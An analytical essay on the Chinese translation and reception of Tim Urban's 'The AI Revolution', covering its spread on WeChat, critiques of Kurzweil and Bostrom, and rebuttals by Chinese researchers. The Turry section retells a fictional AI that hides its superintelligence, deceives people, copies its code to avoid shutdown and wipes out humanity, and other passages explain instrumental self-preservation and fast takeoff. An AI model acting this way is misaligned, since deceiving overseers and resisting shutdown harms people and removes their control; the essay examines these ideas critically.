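# Xie Xiongmaojun's Chinese translation of "The AI Revolution" and its reception in China

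## What was the translation, and how did it spread?

"The AI Revolution" is a long two-part essay about artificial intelligence by Tim Urban, an American who writes the blog Wait But Why. It came out in English in January 2015, and Xie Xiongmaojun (谢熊猫君), a writer on the Chinese website Zhihu, translated it into Chinese early that year. Urban wrote for people who knew nothing about the field and told them that machines far cleverer than any human might arrive within their lifetimes, with either wonderful or fatal results. By June 2015 a Chinese version had alarmed enough people that an AI researcher wrote a magazine column to reassure them.

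The terms "superintelligence" and "existential risk" come up constantly. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" (超级智能 or 超人工智能 in Chinese) to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Urban defines it a little more loosely on Wait But Why, as something that can have a permanent devastating effect on humanity, and adds that people who use the phrase usually mean extinction.

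Xie Xiongmaojun looks like a pen name. 熊猫 (xiongmao) is Chinese for "panda", 君 (jun) is a polite suffix, and the address of Xie's column joins the surname to the English word "panda". No biography of Xie has turned up, nor any later remark by Xie on AI or the translation. It is unclear whether Xie shared Urban's worries or just thought the essay was a good read.

### Why the subject was in the news

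In 2014, Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Early in 2015, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Michael Shermer later quoted all three in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

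Gates did this in a question session on the American discussion site Reddit, after a user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) sarcastically welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and then turned to people who build learning systems, among them Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the founders of the start-up Vicarious. It concluded that none of them expected superintelligence to take them by surprise. LeCun defended Musk a little, saying the comparison with nuclear weapons was exaggerated but had also been misinterpreted.

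The debate began awkwardly, with celebrities from outside the field warning of danger while several prominent researchers inside it told everyone to relax. Urban relies on the celebrities. In the second part of the essay, he quotes Hawking, Gates and Musk together and asks why so many of the world's smartest people are worried if the optimists are right.

People who wanted to learn more after seeing headlines about Hawking had few accessible sources. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book, observed that discussion of long-term AI risk had until then mostly stayed in conference papers, edited volumes and a few journalistic books. Urban's essay used jokes and cartoons and assumed no prior knowledge. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risk, soon recommended it to beginners, with Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, calling it "a perfect primer for the layperson".

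It is harder to say how many Chinese readers had followed the English-language warnings by February 2015, but they certainly can now. In November 2026 the news site Huxiu carried Wang Jing's *盖茨再“吹哨”* (2026), an article from a Chinese WeChat account that includes a shortened translation of an interview with Gates. In the interview, Gates says that AI is without doubt more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He adds that existing models do not yet put humanity at risk of extinction, and he treats extinction as a projection of what could happen if nobody builds controls.

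### From an American blog to WeChat

The first part of Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), "The Road to Superintelligence", appeared on 22 January. The second, "Our Immortality or Extinction", was out by 4 February, when the blogger Kottke (2015) linked to both in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. The essay spread quickly in English. On the day the second part came out, an admirer announced it on a discussion forum, wrote that the first part had been shared 22,000 times on social media, and guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had looked at that first part.

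The best source on the essay's early spread in Chinese is a hostile one, William Wang (王威廉). He was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, working on machine learning and on computer processing of language and speech. His June 2015 column *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory") reported that a Chinese translation of Urban's essay had appeared in February and had spread widely on WeChat (Wang, 2015). If Wang has the month right, the translation appeared within little more than five weeks of the first English instalment, and possibly much sooner.

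On WeChat the essay had a new title, 《人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲》, roughly "Artificial intelligence reaches the singularity: the strongest argument, in three parts". The singularity (奇点) is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. A reader who saw only the title could easily have concluded that AI had already reached this point. The title goes well beyond Urban, who says on Wait But Why that nobody knows when superintelligence will come and uses a survey in which the median estimate for human-level AI was 2040.

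WeChat suited such a headline very well. It began as a messaging app, and by the middle of the decade it was the most popular smartphone app in China, according to What's on Weibo's *Introduction to WeChat*. Besides private chats, it has public accounts. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide* compares these to Substack newsletters: anybody can open one and publish articles to its subscribers, and users read and share such articles every day. Subscribers can forward an article to friends and relatives who don't follow the account, so a long essay on machine intelligence can reach people who would never have looked for one.

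Wang writes that the essay badly startled readers, especially ordinary members of the public, and that many were asking whether AI had really come so far that human beings could only wait to die. This account calls for some caution, because Wang gives no numbers and thought the essay was bad science, and critics have an incentive to exaggerate the reach of what they rebut. Still, it would be odd to spend a column in a computing magazine rebutting an essay that hardly anyone had seen, and the fact that a student at an American university felt the need to answer it suggests that it had spread to some extent.

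The WeChat article was probably Xie's translation, but this is an inference, because Wang never names the translator. Xie's version also dates from early 2015, and a text already on Zhihu would have been the obvious one for a WeChat account to copy. However, an essay this popular could easily have attracted more than one translator within a month. The WeChat headline also mentions three parts, while Urban's essay has two. Somebody may have split the long text into three instalments for phone screens, or the "trilogy" may have come from a different version. A copy of the WeChat article with the translator's name on it would settle the question. Without one, Wang's testimony is firm evidence that a Chinese translation of Urban's essay spread widely, but weaker evidence that the translation was Xie's.

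This account does not draw on the Chinese text, so it is no basis for judging how faithful or readable Xie's translation is. Translations of such essays can leave out material. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a nearly complete translation of "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic. A large Chinese financial news provider published the translation without the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Urban's essay is about the survival of the whole species and contains little about rivalry between states, so a translator in 2015 would have had less reason to cut. But that is a guess about motive and does not show whether Xie cut anything.

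### A reader who came back to it

One reader mentioned Xie by name in a post on a Chinese online forum popular with programmers, just after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, had won. The poster had read the piece a year earlier, reread it because of the win, and reported being scared to death each time.

The rest of the post is mostly links. The poster linked to a column post and an answer on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where users also publish columns, then to both English originals and more than thirty further readings in English. The readings include several entries for Bostrom and some for well-known skeptics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, so anyone who followed the links would have found the other side of the argument too. A copyright notice at the bottom, with Xie's name, forbids commercial reprinting without permission and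 asks everyone else to state the source. Such a notice may be why this copy kept Xie's name, while Wang's account of the WeChat version mentions no translator.

The victory was most likely AlphaGo's 4–1 win over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. If so, the poster first read the essay around spring 2015, within weeks or months of the translation's appearance. This supports the early date for Xie's text, but it relies on one person's recollection of "a year ago".

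An essay about machines overtaking people reads differently in the week when a machine has just beaten one of the best Go players alive, so it is easy to see why the match sent someone back to this one. *奇点降临* (2016) ("The singularity arrives"), an article in the Chinese science journal 科技导报, recalls that two of China's most celebrated players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had both said beforehand that Lee would win easily. The writer also admits to a nameless fear, and complains that people had been wildly hyping the singularity for several years.

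A single forum post is weak evidence. It shows that at least one Chinese reader knew the translation as Xie's, remembered it for a year and thought it worth passing on, but not that this reaction was common. People frightened by an article are probably more likely to post about it than people bored by it.

### How many people read it?

Nobody seems to have published a dated count of views, votes or forwards for Xie's translation on Zhihu or WeChat. The 22,000 shares were of Urban's English text. Wang's word "widely" is the only contemporary estimate of the Chinese readership.

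Figures for later essays of the same type give some sense of scale. AI Frontiers published an analysis of 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western texts on advanced AI. Most of these sources drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six drew more. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, where threads about "AI 2027", an American scenario of a race to superintelligence, reached nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. Counting all sources, the analyst thought that each of those two texts probably had more than a million Chinese readers.

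These numbers can't be assumed to hold for 2015. By 2026 almost everyone had some reason to care about AI, and China had specialist channels ready to summarise a foreign essay the day after it appeared. AI Frontiers singles out two WeChat accounts, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), each with millions of followers. According to ChinaTalk, Yang Jing founded AI Era only in 2015, the year of the translation. Urban's essay therefore reached China when at least one of the main channels was brand new or did not yet exist. It may have found a smaller audience than later essays did, or it may have spread further because it had less competition. Without a count from the time, there is no way to tell which.

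## What does the essay argue, and does the argument hold?

Urban built the essay from the ideas of two people who disagree. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist then working for Google, claimed that technology keeps speeding up and hoped it would soon end death. Bostrom feared that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity while pursuing a goal unrelated to people. Urban connects their views with the older idea that a machine as clever as its designers could redesign itself. The essay's early dates now look better than the reasoning behind them. Urban illustrates his argument about goals with a story that is weaker than the argument itself.

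### From faster progress to superintelligence

In the first part of the essay, Urban imagines a time machine bringing a man from 1750 to 2015, where the shock of seeing the modern world might kill him. To shock someone else as badly, the man would have to bring a person from about 12,000 BC to 1750, and that person would have to go back more than 100,000 years to do the same. The jumps get shorter over time because more advanced societies have more knowledge and better tools, so they progress faster. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He estimates that by 2000 progress was five times as fast as its twentieth-century average, and that the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. Urban concludes that anyone who predicts the next thirty years from the last thirty will greatly underestimate how much will change.

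Urban then sorts AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) does one thing, such as filtering spam or playing chess, and in 2015 it was the only kind that existed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do any intellectual task a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) covers everything above that, from machines slightly cleverer than a person to machines trillions of times cleverer.

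To get from ANI to AGI, engineers need enough computing power and a way to make it intelligent. Urban follows Kurzweil, who estimates that the human brain performs about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. In 2015, $1,000 bought about a thousandth of that computing power, and Urban expected it to buy the full amount by 2025. He bases this on Moore's law, which he describes as computing power doubling every two years. But at that rate it grows only 32-fold (2^5) in a decade, and a thousandfold rise would take until about 2035. Urban's figures for 1985, 1995 and 2005 do rise a thousandfold each decade, so his forecast relies on computing power doubling every year instead of every two.

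Urban admits that nobody knows how to make a computer intelligent, and he offers three strategies. Engineers could copy the brain, either loosely, with artificial neural networks that learn by trial and feedback, or exactly, by scanning a real brain slice by slice and running the copy on a computer. They could imitate evolution by letting programs compete and merging the code of the winners. Or they could build a program whose main skills are researching AI and changing its own code. With hindsight, neural networks deserved more than part of a paragraph, since today's leading systems are very large ones. Brain scanning had little support among senior researchers even then. In the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), 46% of the respondents from two conferences on general AI picked it as one of the approaches that would contribute most,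 but none of the most-cited researchers did.

The self-improving program matters most for the rest of the argument. Urban says there is no reason for a machine to stop at human-level intelligence. Its chips run about ten million times faster than neurons fire, it doesn't get tired, and its copies can share whatever any one of them learns. Suppose it starts out as clever as a dim person and works on improving its own intelligence. By the time it reaches Einstein's level, it is better at that work, so the next improvement is bigger and comes sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described this process in 1965. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Urban imagines a system that understands the world like a four-year-old, works out a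 unified theory of physics within an hour, and ninety minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human.

### Immortality, extinction and Turry

In the second part, on Wait But Why (2015), Urban discusses what such a machine would do. Bostrom thinks of extinction as a permanent state for a species, and Urban notes that 99.9% of species are already extinct. A superintelligence could make another permanent state possible, in which humanity never dies out and individual people need not die either. Urban thinks it would probably lead to one or the other for humanity.

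The essay follows Kurzweil in describing the good outcome. He expects AGI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, with tiny robots in the bloodstream repairing worn-out cells and people gradually replacing their bodies with better parts. He has largely kept to these predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that by 2029 a diligent person will gain back a full year of life for every year that passes. As for the danger, he thinks AI will share human values because people will have merged with it.

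Urban illustrates the unpleasant outcome with a made-up story. A start-up with fifteen employees builds Turry, a robot arm that repeatedly writes the same friendly note to customers. Its programmers give it the single goal of writing and testing as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and continuing to get better at it. Turry improves, learns to talk, and one day asks for samples of casual English. The internet is the obvious source, but company rules forbid connecting a self-learning AI to it. Because rivals are close behind and Turry still seems far below human level, the engineers connect it anyway for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth chokes to death. Turry then takes the planet apart to make solar panels, paper, pens and copies of itself, and sends probes into space to write more notes.

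Turry was already superintelligent when it made the request, and had hidden this. During its hour online it hacked computer systems, tricked people into helping it make microscopic robots that copy themselves, and stored its code elsewhere in case anyone switched it off. The robots later released poison gas everywhere at once.

Bostrom's ideas about goals explain how Turry can be dangerous without turning evil or changing its mind. He holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A handwriting machine that becomes a genius can therefore go on pursuing only handwriting. He also holds that most final goals give a machine some of the same intermediate goals. Turry can't write notes if somebody dismantles it or changes its goal, so people are a threat to it. It also needs energy and atoms, and people are made of atoms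 it could use. Both reasons would still apply if its goal were to write out the digits of pi. Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* includes a shorter version of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned about superintelligence. He compares the danger to that faced by ants when a skyscraper is built on their heap, even though the builders have nothing against them.

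Understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. That is a good reply to the obvious objection that a machine clever enough to fool its makers would understand that they never wanted this. But it shows only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. Urban goes further when he writes that almost any AI will turn out dangerous unless its makers design it very carefully. To know that, he would need to know what goals real training methods tend to produce, and the Turry example doesn't help, because its programmers simply write the goal in. Developers train today's systems on vast numbers of examples and can't look up afterwards what goals, if any, the training has produced. The systems pick up a lot about human values during training, which could be good news, but the difficulty of checking their goals could be bad news.

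The wording of the goal matters too. "As many notes as you can" has no end, so more resources always help. A machine told to write a thousand notes and stop would have far less reason to conquer anything, though it would still have some reason to avoid being switched off before it finished. Urban's best answer is that developers are racing for money and fame, so they will give an early system a crude goal just to get it working and plan to add safety later. Kinder goals can also go wrong. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains. The best proposal Urban found was Yudkowsky's, which is roughly to have the AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Urban was not excited about humanity's fate depending on how a computer interpreted that sentence.

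### Which steps depend on which

Kurzweil's law supports the claim that AGI will come soon, but not the claim that it would be dangerous. Bostrom's claims about goals would apply equally to a machine built in 2300. Bostrom was unsure of the date, and according to Wait But Why he thought superintelligence could be anywhere from ten years away to the end of the century. So even if William Wang's attack on Kurzweil succeeded, it would change the expected date of AGI without weakening the argument that AGI would be dangerous.

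Kurzweil and Bostrom also disagree about speed. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between AGI and the singularity, while Bostrom thinks the jump from AGI to ASI will most likely take minutes, hours or days. Urban blurs this difference by calling the intelligence explosion the ultimate example of Kurzweil's law. The fast version matters particularly for the essay's claim that humanity gets only one chance. Bostrom argues that if the first superintelligence is even a few days ahead of the next, it could suppress all its rivals and rule the world for good. If the move from AGI to ASI takes decades, machines could still end up with terrible goals, but people will probably see weaker systems misbehave first and can try to fix them.

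Turry's weapon is a kind of microscopic robot that optimists such as Kurzweil wanted for medicine, and he expected the technology for it by the 2020s. Eric Drexler, the engineer who laid the foundations of the field, was unimpressed by the related fear that runaway robots would consume the planet, and emailed Urban that "people love scare stories". The argument doesn't depend much on these robots, since a superintelligence could presumably find some other weapon, but relying on them makes the story less plausible than the argument.

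### The dates, then and now

Urban's main evidence about dates is a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

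Urban describes the respondents as hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences, but only 170 of 549 people replied, and 55 of them came from lists unrelated to any conference: 26 members of a Greek AI association and 29 of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Another 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 72 the Oxford conferences on general AI. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes the natural criticism that only the 29 were leading experts and that the largest group came from the general AI meetings, which also had the highest response rate.

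This affects the dates much less than it affects the forecasts of what happens next. The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050 among the most-cited researchers and 2040 in the general AI group. The general AI group put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI at 90%, against 50% for the most-cited researchers, and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, against 8%. People who doubted the idea may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

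Urban also gives 2060 as the median expert's date for ASI, but nobody in the survey gave that answer. He took the 2040 median and added twenty years, his own guess at how long the experts would have allowed for the next step.

Forecasters now give far earlier dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

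| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | AGI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom, median answer | Most human professions at a typical human's level | 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Urban's estimate | ASI | 2060 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

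The forecasters give AI a fair chance of beating top experts at virtually everything more than a decade before the survey's median date for AI matching a typical worker in most professions. This change is more striking because the forecasters' milestone is much harder.

Not everyone goes so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project's own dates also change a lot, and may well change again in either direction. Less than three months earlier, its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already reported that Kokotajlo's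 median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Curves, staircases and sudden takeoffs

Kurzweil's curve has no proper unit. Nobody can measure "progress" across 100,000 years, and the shock of an imaginary time traveller doesn't provide a measure. Kurzweil also says that each wave of technology starts slowly, surges and then levels off. Urban uses this to explain why 2008 to 2015 seemed rather dull, and suggests that a new surge may be coming. But if fast periods confirm Kurzweil's law and slow periods are just gaps between surges, it's hard to see what would count against it. Urban mentions a more specific objection, that each step towards intelligence may be much harder than the last, which would cancel out the acceleration.

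The best reply is to drop the law and extrapolate trends that people can measure and check, as the AI Futures Project has done. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. By November 2026, however, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about five months ahead of their scenario. These misses are respectable for forecasts of something so new. They are a reason to take short-run trends in AI seriously, but they give little support to a law that covers all of human history.

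Intelligence is also hard to put on one scale. Urban draws a staircase with an ant, a chimp and a human on different steps and a superintelligence far above them, but admits in a footnote that he placed the animals without any numerical data. He also talks of an IQ of 12,952, although IQ only compares people with other people. Müller and Bostrom were more careful. They doubted that anybody could measure intelligence along a single dimension, which is partly why they asked about professions. Urban himself describes computers that beat every human at chess but can't tell a dog from a cat, and it is unclear which step they belong on.

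Bostrom's argument doesn't need the staircase, though. To be dangerous, a machine only needs to be better than people at the things that bring power, and Bostrom lists strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and self-improvement among them. This claim is more modest, and it is more useful because researchers can test each ability separately. It also makes the jump from "human level" to "godlike" less automatic, since a machine could be far ahead in research and still poor at persuasion.

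Fast takeoff is the weakest step in the argument. It depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose the first doubling of a machine's ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within two years. If every doubling takes a year, the machine improves steadily and people can observe its progress. If the easy ideas run out and each doubling takes longer, there is no explosion. Urban assumes that the doublings speed up, without much argument. The survey he relies on is evidence against this, with a median estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and only 5% among the most-cited researchers.

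One reason for doubt is that AI research needs computers as well as ideas, and intelligence alone can't produce new data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the usual reply, that smarter researchers get more out of the computers they have. About half of AI's growth since 2020 came from better methods, so ten times as much progress on methods would still make AI improve about five times as fast overall. That would be an enormous change, but much slower than Urban's ninety minutes.

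There is now some direct evidence that AI speeds up its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. However, outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio adds that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to go public.

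Even if METR is right, the process looks different from the one in the essay. Turry's engineers are delighted to see it improving, but it reaches superintelligence so quickly, and hides this so well, that they miss it. At Anthropic, people and AI models build the next model together over months, and both staff and outside assessors can see that the work is speeding up. There is still very little evidence for a takeoff within hours, but one that lasts a year or two no longer sounds far-fetched. That would give people more time to react than Turry's engineers had, although a year is not long to work out how to control something smarter than everyone.

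## What did Chinese AI researchers object to?

William Wang's reply to the translated essay is mostly about Ray Kurzweil and has little to do with takeoff speeds or the goals of machines. Wang published it in June 2015 in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, and asked in the title whether singularity theory is a scientific theory about AI or junk science. He introduced Urban as a politics graduate with a promotional blog, and complained about the essay's frightening vocabulary and its hand-drawn charts, which had no sources or data behind them. As someone who worked in the field, he felt he had to explain whether the theory was science, who Kurzweil was, and how far AI had come.

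### The case against Kurzweil

Wang traces the singularity to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would then end. Kurzweil developed the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In Wang's view, Kurzweil took material for a novel, called it a theory and attached a "Singularity University" and other products to it.

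The US National Academy of Sciences defines a scientific theory as a well-founded explanation of some part of the natural world that brings together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Wang thinks singularity theory obviously fails this test. Nobody has stated it in rigorous mathematics or proved it, it offers no checkable measure, and no repeatable experiment supports it. Ten years after Kurzweil's book, it had produced no useful technology, and mainstream AI researchers had never accepted it.

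Wang then questions Kurzweil's credentials. He searched the archive of the main international AI association and found no papers by Kurzweil. A large computer science database had a handful from the previous twenty years, none with data or experiments. Kurzweil took credit for inventing speech synthesis and speech recognition, but Wang credits Bell Laboratories, IBM and Carnegie Mellon. Wang also suspects a commercial motive. Kurzweil wrote that he took 250 pills a day to live until the singularity, and he sold longevity supplements to his followers. Wang includes a 2010 CBS article's list of eight ways Kurzweil supposedly sold junk science, such as playing on people's fears and quoting celebrities.

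Some of these objections do weaken Kurzweil's forecasts. Anyone who believed in 2045 because a great inventor predicted it has good reason to check his record, and the complaint about measurement is fair. But Wang asks for too much. The Academy's definition doesn't mention mathematics, and Darwin published the theory of evolution without any equations. Forecasts with dates are also testable. If human-level AI doesn't exist by 2030, Kurzweil was wrong. The singularity is a forecast, and nobody expects a forecast of, say, world population to generate new technology.

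Wang's personal attack on Kurzweil is weaker, and patchy. He says he has no space to discuss whether Kurzweil invented the scanner, the optical character reader and the reading machine for blind people, and leaves readers to look into it themselves, even though these are the inventions Kurzweil is best known for. Kurzweil's pills are more relevant, because a man who badly wants to live until 2045 may be tempted to believe that immortality will arrive by then.

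Wang's biggest mistake is accusing Kurzweil of scaring people with talk of a superintelligence that will destroy humanity. In Urban's essay, Kurzweil is the optimist. The warning comes from Nick Bostrom, whom Wang never mentions. Bostrom's argument about goals doesn't depend on Kurzweil's predicted dates. To answer it, Wang would have had to argue that training tends to give machines decent goals, or that people could always switch off a machine with bad ones.

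He comes closest to the second argument at the end, where he quotes a joke by Justine Cassell, who studies conversation between people and computers. She said nobody need fear the robots because their batteries will be flat in twenty minutes. The joke suited the robots of 2015, but Turry makes its own solar panels, and a program in a data centre has no battery.

Wang's remark about the charts is fair, but he ignores the survey of AI researchers, which was the best data in the essay but had many flaws. As an expert, he would have helped readers more by explaining those flaws than by commenting on how many pills Kurzweil takes.

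### "No need at all to worry"

The last part of the column is the most useful, because Wang writes about things he knew at first hand. Speech recognisers made many mistakes with old people, children and strong regional accents. Machine translation between Spanish and English had made some progress, but from Chinese or Arabic into English it was still poor. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, had improved the recognition of speech, images and text, but had brought no scientific breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. Many researchers had the opposite worry from the public's, that their programs weren't intelligent at all. Wang quotes his Carnegie Mellon colleague Eduard Hovy, who asked what the word "bought" means to a computer in the sentence "Xiao Ming bought a car".

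Asked whether the current state of AI gives people any reason to fear for their safety, Wang answers that there is "no need at all to worry". On whether machines will outsmart or wipe out humanity within ten years, he points to a picture of a botched machine translation, in which the English text is an error message from the translation server, and expects more failures like it.

Wang was right that humanity would not go extinct in those ten years, which ended in June 2025. But the essay hadn't predicted that it would, and Urban agreed that the AI of 2015 was narrow, so Wang's list of weaknesses contradicts almost nothing in the essay. The list only reassures people who thought the danger had already arrived, and the WeChat headline may well have given some readers that impression.

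Wang's list of core areas without a breakthrough, which included reasoning and logic, is also out of date. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from the proof-checking program Lean and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. Whether such a system knows what "bought" means in Hovy's sense is still open to argument, but the proof evidently didn't depend on settling that question.

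The proof removes Wang's main reason for not worrying, and it shows that reassurance based on what AI can't do yet can become outdated within about a decade. It doesn't show that AI is dangerous, which would take evidence about AI's goals and whether people can control it, as well as its abilities. The system worked on the problem its makers gave it and produced an answer that a computer can check line by line. No comparable check exists for whether a system has good goals, and a proof in quantum computing theory is no evidence about that either way.

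No later statement by Wang on superintelligence has turned up, so it is unclear whether he still thinks there is nothing to worry about.

### The chatbots that invented a language

Two better-known researchers discussed the subject in 2017, both annoyed by the same news story. Neither is known to have been responding to Urban's essay.

That autumn Song-Chun Zhu, then a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, turned a lecture he had given in Beijing into a very long Chinese essay on the state of AI. The English version, *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, names him as the author. In the Chinese text he complains that since he joined WeChat the year before, friends and relatives have been forwarding him astonishing headlines, which he calls "entertainment AI". He is also tired of doomsday predictions from a physicist who worked on black holes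 in the 1970s and never studied AI. He almost certainly means Stephen Hawking, though he doesn't name him.

Zhu compares all this to the party game in which players whisper a message along a line. The message gets more distorted at every step, and finally comes back to frighten the people who started it. As an example, he describes a radio programme he heard in the car. The presenters said that a programmer at Facebook had noticed two computers talking in a language of their own, that a superintelligence was upgrading itself by the second, and that someone had saved humanity by pulling out the plug.

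If Zhu joined WeChat in 2016, he missed the weeks when the translated essay first circulated there. His complaint supports Wang's view that alarming articles about AI spread easily on WeChat, but it isn't evidence about this particular article.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who now invests in AI companies, had already written about the Facebook story on his Caixin blog in the summer of 2017. He relayed the Facebook researchers' explanation that the two bots had used ordinary English words, but their training hadn't rewarded them for keeping to English grammar. Lee concluded that the bots' English just wasn't very good. Facebook ended the experiment because it wanted bots that could talk to people.

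Lee then wrote that, after 37 years of AI research, development and investment, he could say that sensational talk of "superintelligence" and "exterminating humanity" had no real engineering basis. His firm, 创新工场 (Sinovation Ventures), published a version that presents this as an earlier remark, so he may have first said it slightly before the post. Lee thought that too much fear would distract the public from AI's opportunities and its more urgent problems. He had named those problems in a New York Times column in June, which Zhang Zhiying (2017) summarised for Chinese readers in *李开复、马云所见略同*. According to that summary, the problems were lost jobs, inequality, and the concentration of AI wealth in the United States and China. Lee considered machines that control people an interesting question, but centuries away if they ever came.

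Lee's claim is better than Wang's because he says what is missing. In an English column reproduced in the same post, he wrote that there were "no known engineering algorithms" for general AI and that he didn't expect any for decades, if ever. It was reasonable for an engineer to say in 2017 that no such algorithms were known, but his forecast doesn't follow from that, because if nobody knows how to build something, they can't know how long it will take. That same summer, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design on which today's large language models are based.

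Wang's test of motive should apply to Lee too. In his English column, Lee recommends practical robots over humanlike ones and mentions six companies in which his firm had invested. His blog post ends with an advertisement for his ten-hour course on AI. Lee may still be right, but anyone who discounts Kurzweil's hopes because he sells supplements should also discount Lee's calm a little because of his business interests in AI.

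Many others shared their view. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said in 2016 that AlphaGo was a revolutionary advance in narrow AI, but that the singularity was still a long way off. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (Zhu Yehua, 2017) quoted him in an overview of the debate, where most of the warnings came from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

### Crows, parrots and the character for virtue

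Song-Chun Zhu complained about headlines, but his more fundamental objection was technical. He compared the chatbots of 2017 to parrots, which can repeat words without connecting them to anything in the world. He wanted AI to be more like a crow. Researchers in Japan have watched wild crows drop nuts onto a road for cars to crack. According to Zhu, one crow also worked out what traffic lights do, waited on a wire above a pedestrian crossing, and collected its nut when the cars stopped. It had no large set of training examples, and it could not learn about traffic by being hit, because that could kill it.

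Zhu objects to deep learning as a route to intelligence, but he accepts that machines could become intelligent. He takes the crow as proof that a solution exists and can fit in a very small brain. He even writes that human-level AI is close, provided researchers choose the right problems. He now looks at least partly mistaken about deep learning. Systems built with the methods he disliked, using huge amounts of data and computing power, can do far more than chatter, although they still need vastly more examples than a crow does.

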